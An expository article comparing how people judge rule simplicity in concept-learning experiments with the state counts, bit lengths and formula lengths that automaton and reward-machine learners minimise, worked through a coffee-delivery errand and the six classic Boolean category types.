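# Human judgements of rule simplicity and the description-length measures of automaton learners

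## What counts as a simple rule for a person, and for a program that learns automata?

More than one rule can fit any finite set of examples, so a learner, human or machine, needs some way to choose between them, and the usual choice is the simplest. Programs that learn a task as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, keep the smallest automaton that fits the examples. People also prefer simple rules when they learn a category, follow a procedure or set somebody else a task. Psychologists and economists have measured this preference in at least six ways, and it is not at all clear that any of them agrees with a count of states.

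One small errand supplies most of the vocabulary for the comparison: fetch coffee, then take it to the office.

### The coffee task as an automaton

The errand comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent moves one square at a time through a toy office, a grid twelve squares wide and nine high with a coffee machine, an office and a few other marked places. For this errand, each step can be recorded as just one of three events: the agent is at the coffee machine ("coffee"), at the office ("office") or anywhere else ("nothing").

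A trace is the recorded sequence of events from one attempt. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts next to the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks two squares down to the office. The trace is "nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office".

A finite automaton reads such events one at a time and changes state by a fixed table. One state is the start. Some states are accepting, which means that a trace ending there counts as a success. For the coffee task the table looks like this:

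| Current state | After "coffee" | After "office" | After "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (start) | Carrying | Empty-handed | Empty-handed |
| Carrying | Carrying | Done | Carrying |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done |

Each cell is a transition, drawn as an arrow in a diagram of the automaton. "Done" is an absorbing state, which the automaton never leaves once it enters. On the trace above, the automaton stays empty-handed after the first event, moves to "carrying" at the coffee machine, stays in that state for two steps and moves to "done" at the office. It needs at least three states because an office visit completes the errand only if the agent has coffee, so the automaton must distinguish having coffee from not having it, and both from having already completed the errand.

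A reward machine is a finite automaton whose transitions give rewards. Here the transition from "carrying" to "done" gives 1 and every other transition gives 0. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use such machines to define tasks in which the reward depends on what happened earlier. Standing in the office gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on where the agent has been, so the reward can be defined from the agent's current square and the machine's state together, but not from the square alone. Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot define a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits.

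Even the count of three states depends on conventions and on how the task is worded. Toro Icarte and colleagues list final states separately, so they describe coffee delivery with two states. If the agent should keep delivering coffee indefinitely, the office visit can lead straight back to "empty-handed", with a reward of 1 each time, and two states are enough in total. If breaking a decoration in the building counts as failure, and the machine has to distinguish failure from success, it needs four states.

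Infinitely many automata fit any finite set of traces. One extreme is a tree with a separate path for every recorded trace, which always fits but does not generalise to new traces, as Merrill (2021) points out in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. Learners therefore look for the smallest automaton that fits, in the hope that it will generalise better. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, say that minimal reward machines make learning faster and are easier to interpret.

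The hope can fail if the five-event trace above is the only example and the errand is unfinished until its last step. A two-state automaton for "reach the office" then fits as well as the three-state one, and a learner that minimises states will return the smaller machine. Only a trace in which the agent enters the office empty-handed and the attempt continues can rule that machine out. The search can also be slow. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so the time taken by every known method can, in the worst case, grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

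### States, transitions, bits and formulas

A rule's state count is the number of states in the smallest automaton for it. Finding that automaton from examples is hard, but shrinking an existing automaton is easy. A standard procedure does this in time roughly proportional to the number of states, and the result is unique apart from the names of the states. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, therefore treat the count as a natural measure of complexity. The measure is coarse because many tasks have the same state count. With two possible events, 2 distinct tasks need one state, 24 need two, 1,028 need three and 56,014 need four.

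Transition count separates some of these ties, but there are different ways to count transitions. The coffee table has nine cells. Most drawings use one arrow for all events that lead from the same state to the same next state, which gives five arrows. The economists Banks and Sundaram count only the arrows in excess of the number of states, since every new state adds at least one arrow, so the coffee task has two. Oprea uses their version in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, an experiment in which people carried out small automata by hand.

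Description length is the number of bits or symbols that it takes to write a rule in a fixed language. A simple code for an automaton with n states and k events goes through the table cell by cell. Each of the n·k cells names a next state, which takes log2(n) bits, and each state needs one further bit to mark it as accepting or not:

length = n·k·log2(n) + n bits

For the coffee task with three events, this gives 3·3·log2(3) + 3, or about 17.3 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 157,464, the number of ways to fill in a table of that size. The code is a little wasteful. With two events and three states, it allows 5,832 tables for only 1,028 distinct tasks, because renaming the states changes the table but not the task, and some tables contain states the task does not need.

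This code ranks tasks exactly as state count does as long as the set of events stays fixed, but the lengths change a great deal when the set changes. The full toy office has eight kinds of marked place, and the general definition of a reward machine allows any combination of them to hold at once, which makes 256 possible events. The coffee errand still needs three states, but its table now takes about 1,220 bits. Designers avoid writing such tables by putting a short logical condition on each arrow, and then the length of the conditions matters too.

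Another measure of simplicity is the length of the formula that expresses a rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In LTL, the coffee task is "eventually (coffee and eventually office)". This formula has five symbols, counting each operator and each event as one and ignoring brackets. The length depends on the notation. Hernández-Orallo and Telle mention regular expressions, which are patterns built from alternatives and repetition, as an alternative to counting states. As a regular expression, the coffee task is any number of non-coffee events, then coffee, then any number of non-office events, then office, then anything. Spelling out the alternatives takes nine mentions of events, compared with two in LTL.

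### Description length as a principle of learning

The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses such lengths to choose between rules. It selects the rule that gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data together. Any examples the rule gets wrong must be written out as exceptions, which lengthens the description. The learner that Parac and colleagues use applies a similar criterion. It writes the automaton as a logic program and minimises the program's length plus a penalty for every example the program fails to cover. An infinite penalty marks an example that the program must cover.

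If the rule has to fit every example, MDL reduces to picking the shortest rule that fits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define the MDL learner this way and give the standard guarantee for it. Suppose the true rule takes L bits and the learner sees m examples, drawn independently from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule errs on at most a share

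(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new examples from that source. The coffee task costs 17.3 bits, plus about 3 to announce that n is 3. So roughly 170 traces are enough to hold the error to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. If the agent passed the coffee machine first in every training attempt, "reach the office" would fit them all with a description of just 8 bits, and the learner would choose it. Yang and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. Under their definition, at most 2^b rules can have descriptions of b bits or fewer, so a code cannot make every rule short. This limits any attempt to make a learner's measure more human.

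All these lengths depend on the language of description. Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to avoid this dependence. It is the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose programming language, that produces a given object. For a rule, the program must classify every trace correctly. No program can compute this length in general, because ruling out shorter candidates would require knowing whether they ever stop running, and no general method can decide that.

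The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can matter. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B. A programmer can write an interpreter in A, a program that runs any B program. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for an object x, and the two together form an A program for x. Hence

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where K stands for the complexity in each language and c is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument runs the other way. With c large enough for both directions, the two complexities never differ by more than c.

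The constant c hardly matters for very long objects, but it matters a lot for errands because it can be large, as Hernández-Orallo and Telle note. An interpreter of a few hundred bits would be compact, yet the whole coffee task takes only 17 bits. The theorem guarantees that two languages will rank two objects the same way only when the objects' description lengths differ by more than 2c. For smaller differences, it allows either order. Somebody could design a general-purpose language that gives each rule on any short list a one-symbol name, so the choice of primitives, the operations that a language supplies ready-made, can decide which small rules have short descriptions. The rules that people learn or carry out in experiments tend to be about the size of the coffee task, so the theorem doesn't help rank them.

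### Measuring simplicity in people

Research on people has no agreed definition of complexity. *A robust measure of complexity* (2025) observes that scholars use the word casually, without consensus on its meaning, and suggests that this may be why so many have focused on measuring complexity.

Researchers often measure how simple a rule is for a person by the errors the person makes while learning it or trying to remember what it produced. In *The language of geometry*, the length of the shortest expression for a sequence of spatial positions, in a small formal language, predicted adults' average error rate very well. For *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, people heard or saw sequences built from two items and had to notice violations. Description length accounted for a significant part of the differences in how well they did, except for sequences of only six items. This exception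 makes sense if people compress a sequence only when it is too long to hold in memory as it stands.

Time is another measure of a rule's simplicity, and money is a less familiar one. Oprea gave each person a rule such as "type x until you see b, then type y for ever", showed them twenty random letters one at a time, and recorded how long they took and whether they made mistakes. Afterwards the same people named the lowest payment they would accept to carry out the rule again instead of typing a single letter repeatedly for $2. Somebody who asks for at least $2.90 is giving up as much as 90 cents to avoid the rule, and Oprea takes that 90 cents as the rule's cost.

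A different approach is to show people data that several rules fit and see which rule they settle on. This comes closest to what an automaton learner does. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) asked people to predict the next outputs of simple processes, and found that they tended to favour the same simple models where more than one fitted. People often could not describe the model they were using, even when their predictions were right. Finally, researchers can ask people how complex a problem seems. In *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, Gabaix and Graeber develop a method for measuring this perceived complexity for the person facing the problem.

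Learning a rule, carrying it out, choosing it and explaining it are different activities, and there is no reason to expect them all to rank rules in the same order. A claim that a rule is "simple for people" should therefore specify the activity. A rule that is quick to state may be tedious to follow. In Oprea's data, two of the rules have two states each and equal numbers of transitions, and people would on average give up $1.00 to avoid either, but 17 per cent of people made a mistake on one and 8 per cent on the other. The time people took over the rules was also barely correlated with how much they would pay to avoid them (0.08).

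The machine measures also differ from one another, for example in how they compare the coffee errand with the rule "visit the coffee machine an even number of times." This is a parity rule, meaning that it depends on whether a count is odd or even.

| Measure | Fetch coffee, then take it to the office | Visit the coffee machine an even number of times |
|---|---|---|
| States | 3 | 2 |
| Cells in the table | 9 | 6 |
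| Arrows in excess of states | 2 | 2 |
| Bits, with three events | 17.3 | 8 |
| Symbols in LTL | 5 | no formula exists |

A learner that minimises states or bits will choose the parity rule whenever both rules fit. One that searches for short LTL formulas can never find it, because LTL cannot track odd and even over sequences of arbitrary length. Most people would probably call the coffee errand more natural, but that is a guess, which the measures above could help test. Are the tasks that people find natural short in states, in bits or in formula length? Where do the human and machine rankings differ, and can a learner's measure move closer to the human one without losing what made the smallest automaton attractive?

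## Are logically shorter concepts easier for people to learn?

Logically shorter concepts are generally easier for people to learn. But formula length explains at most about half of the differences in difficulty, and state count gives the same rank to the types of concept that people find hardest and easiest. The evidence comes from Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by yes-or-no features joined by "and", "or" and "not". Boolean concepts don't involve a sequence of events, so they are less like errands than automata are. They are useful because a researcher can list every possible concept up to a given size, find a short formula for each, and compare its length with the mistakes people make.

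### Six ways to sort eight objects

Three yes-or-no features, such as size, shape and colour, give eight objects, and there are 70 ways to put four of them in a category and leave the other four out. Many of these groupings have the same logical form, as "small things" and "black things" do, so only six are structurally distinct (*A boundedly rational model for category learning*, 2024). Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested all six in 1961. In the table, the digits stand for size (0 small, 1 large), shape (0 circle, 1 square) and colour (0 white, 1 black).

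| Type | Members | In words | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | small | easiest |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | small circles and large squares | second |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | small, except the black square, plus the large black circle | joint third |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | small, except the black square, plus the large white circle | joint third |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | small, except the black square, plus the large black square | joint third |
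| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | an even number of the features "large", "square" and "black" | hardest |

In the first of the 1961 studies, people saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged and gradually learned the category. In two later studies, they saw all eight objects already sorted, and had to remember the grouping and state it as a rule. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) report in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* that the order of difficulty was highly consistent across these methods.

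The original sample was small. According to *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1994 with 120 people, who continued until they made no mistakes in four consecutive runs through the eight objects or reached 400 trials. They found the same order of difficulty. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, Kurtz (2005) points out a weakness in their design. Each person learned two of the types, so half the data came from people who had already spent up to 400 trials sorting the same objects in another way.

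One explanation for the order of difficulty is the number of features a person has to attend to, which is one for Type I, two for Type II and three for the rest. This does not explain why Type VI is so much harder than Types III to V.

### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, offered a different explanation. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula for it. Feldman started with a formula that lists every member in full, which takes 12 mentions for four members with three features each. He then shortened the formula by factoring. For example, "small and circular, or small and square" becomes "small and (circular or square)", which reduces to "small" because every object is either circular or square. Exact minimisation becomes impractical as formulas grow, so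 Feldman used approximate techniques. The six types had complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 mentions, which matches the classic order.

Six concepts are a small sample for testing a law. Feldman tested 41 types, covering every concept with three or four features and two, three or four members. The 215 participants each worked on one family of concepts.

| Features | Members | Types in the family | People | Times each person went through the set |
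|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 44 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 57 | 1 |

The objects were drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For each concept, a screen showed the members of an invented species in the upper half and all the other amoebas in the lower half. It stayed up for five seconds per object in the smaller group, for a total of 10, 15 or 20 seconds. The amoebas then appeared one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to indicate whether each one belonged to the species.

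People saw each type in two versions, unless its two groups were equal in size. In the "Up" version the smaller group was the species, and in the "Down" version the larger one was. Feldman calls this difference parity, though it is unrelated to odd and even numbers. A concept and its opposite have the same Boolean complexity, because a single "not" turns one into the other without mentioning any more features. People still did better with the Up versions in every family.

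Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Complexity and the Up/Down difference together explained 50 per cent of the variance in accuracy across the 76 versions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percentage points of this to the Up/Down difference, which leaves roughly 30 for complexity. Within single families, complexity explained between 37 and 98 per cent of the variance, but two of the families contain only three types, and a straight line often fits three points well. Feldman describes difficulty in the abstract as "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity. That is too strong for these data, and Feldman acknowledges in the paper that much of the variation is unexplained, especially with four features and in the Down versions.

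The Up/Down difference also explains why people learn "red and square" more easily than "red or square", although both formulas mention two features. Psychologists in the 1960s took the difference in difficulty as evidence that logical length did not matter much. Feldman points out that the "and" concept picks out one of four combinations and the "or" concept three of four, so they are Up and Down versions of a single type. State count cannot explain the difference either, because swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of an automaton gives the opposite rule with the same number of states.

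### From formulas to bits

Formula length works as a measure of complexity for yes-or-no features but not for continuous ones such as height. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, therefore used the minimum description length (MDL) principle to measure the complexity of categories in bits.

Fass and Feldman had 14 participants play a video game in which they had to land friendly spaceships and destroy enemy ones. The ships varied in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. The researchers divided the possible combinations into a four-by-four grid and made four of its squares the positive category. These squares could form a block or a strip, or be scattered across the grid. Each person played 12 five-minute games, one for each of 12 patterns.

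The description language has a symbol for every rectangle that fits on the grid. The ten sizes of rectangle are treated as equally likely, as are the possible positions for each size. A block of two by two squares can lie in nine places, so it takes log2(10 × 9), or about 6.5 bits. A single square can lie in 16 places and takes 7.3 bits, so naming four scattered squares one by one takes 29.3 bits. Naming a rectangle that is too big and then specifying which squares inside it belong to the pattern often takes fewer bits. The shortest descriptions of the 12 patterns ranged from 6.3 to 26.9 bits, so the most irregular pattern hardly compressed at all.

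Performance declined as description length increased, and length explained 38 per cent of the variance. This figure is not comparable with Feldman's 50 per cent, which came from a regression on one average score for each version of a concept. Fass and Feldman's regression used 168 individual scores, which also reflect each person's skill at the game, and no measure of the concepts could explain differences in skill.

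Fass and Feldman also predicted individual decisions from the rule that was shortest at that moment of the game. The correlation between these predictions and people's decisions was 0.51 for one pattern and only 0.05 for the most irregular. Fass and Feldman had chosen to describe the patterns with rectangles, which suit a grid. They conclude that people probably minimise something like description length, but in a code that nobody has yet identified.

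*Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) reports a later experiment in which the trend was much weaker. The experiment used three colours and three shapes, and replaced Boolean complexity with "algebraic complexity". This measure breaks a category down into regularities that hold for all its members, such as "if it is red, it is not a square", and gives more weight to those that involve more features. Among 14 students, algebraic complexity explained 6 per cent of the variance for one family of categories and 11 per cent for the other. These are again individual scores, so some of the unexplained variance is noise.

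### Formulas that were not the shortest

The neat fit with the six classic types no longer held once Vigo (2006), in *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts*, applied a better method of shortening formulas and found that some of Feldman's were longer than necessary. In the clearest case, Type III, Feldman's formula amounts to "small, except the black square, plus the large black circle", which names features six times. The same four objects can be described as "small white ones and black circles", which names features only four times.

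Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the corrected lengths of the six types as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Type I is still the shortest and Type VI the longest. But Type III now ties with Type II, although people in the classic experiments learned Type II faster. Types III, IV and V no longer tie with one another.

Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that nine of Feldman's 41 values were not minimal. Across all 41 types, leaving out the Down versions, Feldman's original values explained 45 per cent of the variance and the corrected values explained 42 per cent. The corrections therefore barely weakened the broad trend, but they removed the exact match with the six types, which had made the idea so appealing.

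Goodwin and Johnson-Laird object that there is no good reason to restrict formulas to "and", "or" and "not". Exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both) is an ordinary enough idea. If it is also a primitive, Type II needs two feature mentions and Type VI only three, while Type III still needs four. Type VI, the hardest type to learn, would then have a shorter formula than Type III, which people learn much more easily.

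They also doubt that people form minimal formulas at all. In an earlier experiment, they asked people to work out which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then to describe what they had learned. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas. Many people used expressions from outside Boolean logic, such as "in the same position" or a number of switches. The length of the minimal formula could still have predicted which concepts were hard, even if nobody had the formula in mind, but in this experiment it did not.

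### Rival measures

Vigo's alternative is based on invariance. Take every member of a category, reverse one feature, and see what share of the results are still members. For Type II, reversing size throws out every member, and so does reversing shape, but reversing colour changes nothing. The three shares are 0, 0 and 1. For Type IV each share is one half. Vigo combines the shares into a single degree of invariance, Φ, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and defines

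structural complexity = number of members / (Φ + 1)

This gives 4/(1 + 1) = 2 for Type II and 4/(0.87 + 1) = 2.14 for Type IV. Adding the shares without squaring them would give Type IV more invariance than Type II (1.5 against 1) and reverse their order. Because the formula includes the number of members, it also makes most Down versions more complex than their Up versions, so Vigo does not need a separate term for that effect.

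Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count mental models instead. Each model represents one possibility, and people merge possibilities when a feature makes no difference. For example, "small white circle" and "small white square" become "small white". Merging the black circles in the same way leaves Type III with two models instead of four.

The table shows how these measures rank the six types.

| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
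|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's formulas | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest formulas | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Algebraic complexity | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vigo's structural complexity | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 4.00 |
| Mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Apart from Feldman's original values, only Vigo's measure puts Type II ahead of Type III. It also did best on the 41 types without Down versions, explaining 64 per cent of the variance. With the Down versions included, it explained 42 per cent, compared with about 50 for algebraic complexity and 57 for the number of mental models. The last figure comes from the proponents of the mental-model account, who also found that algebraic complexity explained some variance that the number of models did not.

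These findings do little to weaken the idea that people prefer short descriptions. A set of mental models closely resembles a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", as Goodwin and Johnson-Laird acknowledge, so counting models is a way of measuring length in a particular notation. A model that learns rules from a probabilistic grammar also reproduces the classic order, according to *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024).

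Exemplar models are a more radical alternative because they use no rules. They store the examples they have seen and assign a new object to the category whose stored examples it most resembles. ALCOVE, the best-known version, also learns how much attention to give each feature. It reproduces the classic order of difficulty, and Nosofsky and colleagues found that it fitted their 1994 data better than the competing models they tried.

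*The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) treats the effect of complexity as evidence against exemplar theories, since they involve no attempt to summarise the examples. Aitkin and Feldman make the more careful claim that complex categories are harder for exemplar models too, but only as a by-product, and by an amount that depends on how the model is tuned. ALCOVE gets the six classic types right, but it explained 21 per cent of the variance across the 76 versions in Feldman's data, according to a later analysis by Feldman that Vigo cites. The six types are therefore evidently not a demanding test.

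### When Type II loses its advantage

The classic order depends on the experiment. Kurtz taught 109 students Type I, II or IV, using patterned squares whose features were less obvious than black against white or circle against square. During training, people were right 71 per cent of the time on Type II and 72 per cent on Type IV, and both groups scored 82 per cent in the final test. More of the Type II group reached perfect performance (44 per cent against 26), but the difference was not statistically significant.

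Kurtz, Levering and colleagues published a follow-up in 2013 that reviewed earlier studies and reported a series of new experiments. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) summarises the finding that Type II is no easier to learn than Types III to V unless the instructions encourage people to form rules or attend to particular features.

In some settings, Type II is harder to learn than Types III to V. This was true for adults when the objects were colours that differed in brightness, saturation and hue, which are difficult to separate by eye. It was also true for four rhesus monkeys. Among children aged three, five and eight who tried the first four types, Type II was the hardest. The full order in such cases, from easiest to hardest, is I, IV, III, V, II, VI, and it is clearest for the adults.

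Similarity explains why. Each object has three near neighbours, which differ from it in a single feature. In Type II, one of these is in the object's own category and two are in the other. In Type IV, the average is one and a half in each. People will therefore do better on Type IV if they go by overall resemblance, and better on Type II if they notice that colour is irrelevant there.

Pape and colleagues account for both orders with one formula. They add up the uncertainty about an object's category when zero, one, two and three of its features are known. With no features known, the uncertainty is 1 bit for all six types. For Type II, knowing one feature doesn't reduce it. Knowing both size and shape reduces it to zero, but knowing any other pair leaves 1 bit. The total for Type II is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 with the best choice of features, and 2.67 averaged over all choices. For Type IV it is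 2.31 either way. So people should find Type II easier than Type IV if they can pick out the useful features, and harder if they can't.

The experiments by Kurtz, Levering and colleagues also weaken the objection to Feldman's formulas. If Type II is no easier to learn than Type III under ordinary instructions, a measure that gives both a length of four is not obviously wrong. Type VI is the hardest to learn, whatever the order of the middle types.

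### Type II and Type VI as automata

Type VI is a parity rule over three features, and parity is cheap for an automaton. Suppose the machine reads the size, shape and colour of an object in turn, each as a plain 0 or 1. It must classify the eight possible sequences correctly, and its behaviour on longer or shorter ones does not matter. Two states are enough for Type VI:

| Current state | After 0 | After 1 |
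|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

Two states are not enough for Type II, where membership depends on whether the first two digits match and the third digit is irrelevant. After two digits, a two-state machine would have to be in one state if they matched and in the other if they did not. From the "match" state, both 0 and 1 must lead to the accepting state, and from the "mismatch" state both must lead to the non-accepting one. So 0 and 1 have the same effect in each state, which means that the machine's state after two digits cannot depend on whether they matched.

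Two states are still not enough for Type II if the features are read in another order. If the last digit matters, 0 and 1 must lead to different states from each of the two states. The machine's output then depends either on the last digit alone or on whether the number of 1s among all three digits is odd or even, and neither rule is Type II. Three states are enough if colour comes first, because the extra state can be a start state that leads to the same next state whether the digit is 0 or 1.

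State count therefore ranks Type VI as simpler than Type II, the reverse of the human order. Bits give the same result. By the simple code for automata, with two events, Type VI takes 6 bits and Type II about 12.5. The reversal extends to the other types as well:

| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic human order | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 6 |
| States, with features in the best order | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
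| Nodes in a decision diagram, with features in the best order | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The two types that fit into two states are the easiest for people and the hardest.

The coffee errand fits this classification if each trace has exactly three events, each either "coffee" or "office". Four of the eight possible traces complete the errand by having "coffee" somewhere before "office", and these form a Type III concept. The traces with an even number of coffee visits form a Type VI concept. A learner that minimises states prefers this parity rule, while people learn Type III with far fewer errors than Type VI. This supports the guess that people would find the errand more natural, although the people in these experiments saw sets of features, not sequences of events.

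That difference may matter, because the reversal depends on recording every feature as 0 or 1. If the events are instead "small", "large", "circle", "square", "white" and "black", the automaton can stay in the same state on "white" and "black", and Type II then needs only two states as well. Types I, II and VI all tie, which still matches human learning poorly.

Binary decision diagrams match the human order better. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) describes them as a compact representation of Boolean functions from computer science and electrical engineering. Each node stands for exactly one feature and has an arrow for each of that feature's two values. Counting nodes, as in the last row of the table, gives an order close to the classic human one. Type VI has the most nodes, and Types II and III are the only types that people separated but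 the node count does not.

Type VI therefore needs only a small automaton, because the same two states handle size, shape and colour. A person looking at an amoeba has no particular reason to treat the size of a nucleus and its shading as two occurrences of the same thing. But "coffee" is the same event each time it appears in a trace, so reusing the states reflects a real repetition. Experiments with sequences are needed to find out whether people make use of that repetition.

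## In what vocabulary are human rules short?

Any count of symbols depends on which operations have their own symbol. Exclusive "or" (XOR) is the standard example because, as Goodwin and Johnson-Laird objected, making it a primitive gives the hardest of the six classic types a shorter formula than Type III. Psychologists have since tried to infer people's primitives from their answers. The results rule out the sparsest vocabularies and favour fairly rich ones, with words for "some" and "every" and several logical connectives. They have not identified a single vocabulary, and simulations suggest that doing so would take unusually good data.

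This research assumes a language of thought, a hypothesised mental language in which people build concepts from basic operations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the modern version of the idea in the 1970s.

### From a grammar to a description length

To turn a vocabulary into a measure of simplicity, researchers write a grammar for it. A grammar consists of productions, each of which replaces a placeholder with something more specific, and each production has a probability. This small grammar generates rules about two features, "red" and "square":

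| Placeholder | Replacement | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | FEATURE | 1/2 | 1 |
| RULE | not RULE | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| RULE | RULE and RULE | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| RULE | RULE or RULE | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| FEATURE | red | 1/2 | 1 |
| FEATURE | square | 1/2 | 1 |

Generation starts from RULE and continues until no placeholders remain. For "red or square", RULE becomes "RULE or RULE", each of the two new placeholders becomes FEATURE, and these become "red" and "square". That makes five productions. The prior of a rule is the product of the probabilities of its productions:

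P(rule) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

For "red or square" this is 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/96. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log2 P(rule) = −log2 p₁ − log2 p₂ − … − log2 pₖ

An efficient code uses about −log2 p bits for an outcome of probability p. Adding up the bits for the productions that generate a rule gives its description length, which is 6.6 bits for "red or square". The most probable rule is therefore also the shortest, provided that each production's length in bits is −log2 of its probability.

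The grammar has no symbol for XOR, so the shortest way to write it is "(red or square) and not (red and square)", which has four operators and four feature mentions. Suppose XOR becomes a primitive and the four operators each have a probability of 1/8.

| Rule | Grammar without XOR | Grammar with XOR |
|---|---|---|
| red or square | 3 symbols, 6.6 bits | 3 symbols, 7 bits |
| red or square, but not both | 8 symbols, 18.3 bits | 3 symbols, 7 bits |

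The new primitive shortens one rule by 11.3 bits, but it lengthens every use of "and", "or" or "not" by 0.4 bits, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

The bit code for automata is a grammar too. Each cell of the table specifies one of n next states, and each choice has probability 1/n. But a learner could treat some choices as more likely than others. Suppose staying in the same state has probability 3/4 and the other states share the remaining 1/4 equally. Seven of the nine cells in the coffee table keep the same state, so the description of the coffee task falls from 17.3 bits to 11.9. The rule "visit the coffee machine an even number of times" falls only from 8 bits to 7.7. The parity rule is still shorter, but the difference has shrunk from 9.3 bits to 4.2, even though each automaton has the same number of states as before.

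### Rational Rules

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) used a prior of this kind to model how people learn categories. In its model, Rational Rules, a definition is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of conditions that must all hold, as in "small and white, or round and black". At each step the grammar either adds another alternative or stops, and it builds each alternative from conditions in the same way. For each condition, it selects a feature and then a value. With four features and equal probabilities, the definition "feature 1 is 0" takes 7 bits.

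Goodman and colleagues saw no good reason to fix the probabilities in advance, so they averaged over all possible values. Their formula then gives "feature 1 is 0" a prior of 1/288, or 8.2 bits. (The value in the paper, 0.0017, is half of what the formula gives.) A definition with two alternatives of two conditions each takes 24.0 bits if it mentions four different features, and 22.6 if it mentions one feature twice. With fixed, equal probabilities, both would take 21 bits. Under averaging, repeating a feature takes fewer bits than using a new one because each use of a feature is evidence that the grammar uses that feature often. The model therefore tends to concentrate on a few features, as people do.

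The other half of the model deals with unreliable examples. Any example may be an outlier, with probability e^(−b), where b is a number the researchers choose. If a rule F gets Q of the examples wrong, then

P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) · e^(−bQ)

In bits, the best rule minimises −log2 P(F) + 1.44·b·Q. This is the minimum description length principle again, with a fixed number of bits added for each exception.

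The vocabulary affects how much evidence a learner needs. A red square that does not belong to the category counts against "red or square" but fits the XOR rule. If b is 1 and these are the only two candidates, a learner using the grammar without XOR needs nine such objects before the XOR rule becomes more probable. With XOR as a primitive, the two rules start equally probable, so one object is enough.

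Goodman and colleagues tested the model on a well-known set of nine training objects with four features, five in category A and four in category B. The rule "feature 1 is 0" classifies seven of them correctly, and a rule with four conditions classifies all nine. Under the priors above, the longer rule becomes the more probable one once b exceeds about 5.5. In the model, showing the examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so people should start with a simple rule that has exceptions and move to a more complicated one as training continues. People did this in another experiment, relying first on two features that were each fairly informative and later on a combination of two others that was perfectly informative. The model explained 69 per cent of the variance in their judgements after one round of training and 95 per cent at the end.

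For the nine-object category, people also judged seven objects they had not seen in training. With b set to 1, the model explained 98 per cent of the variance in how often people put each of the 16 objects in category A. People put the object 0000, one of the seven new ones, in category A 82 per cent of the time, because most of the plausible rules put it there. Many psychologists had abandoned rules because of results like this. They argued that a rule either applies to an object or does not, so it cannot make one object a better member of a category than another. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person holds only one or a few rules, and that the gradations come from uncertainty about which rule is right.

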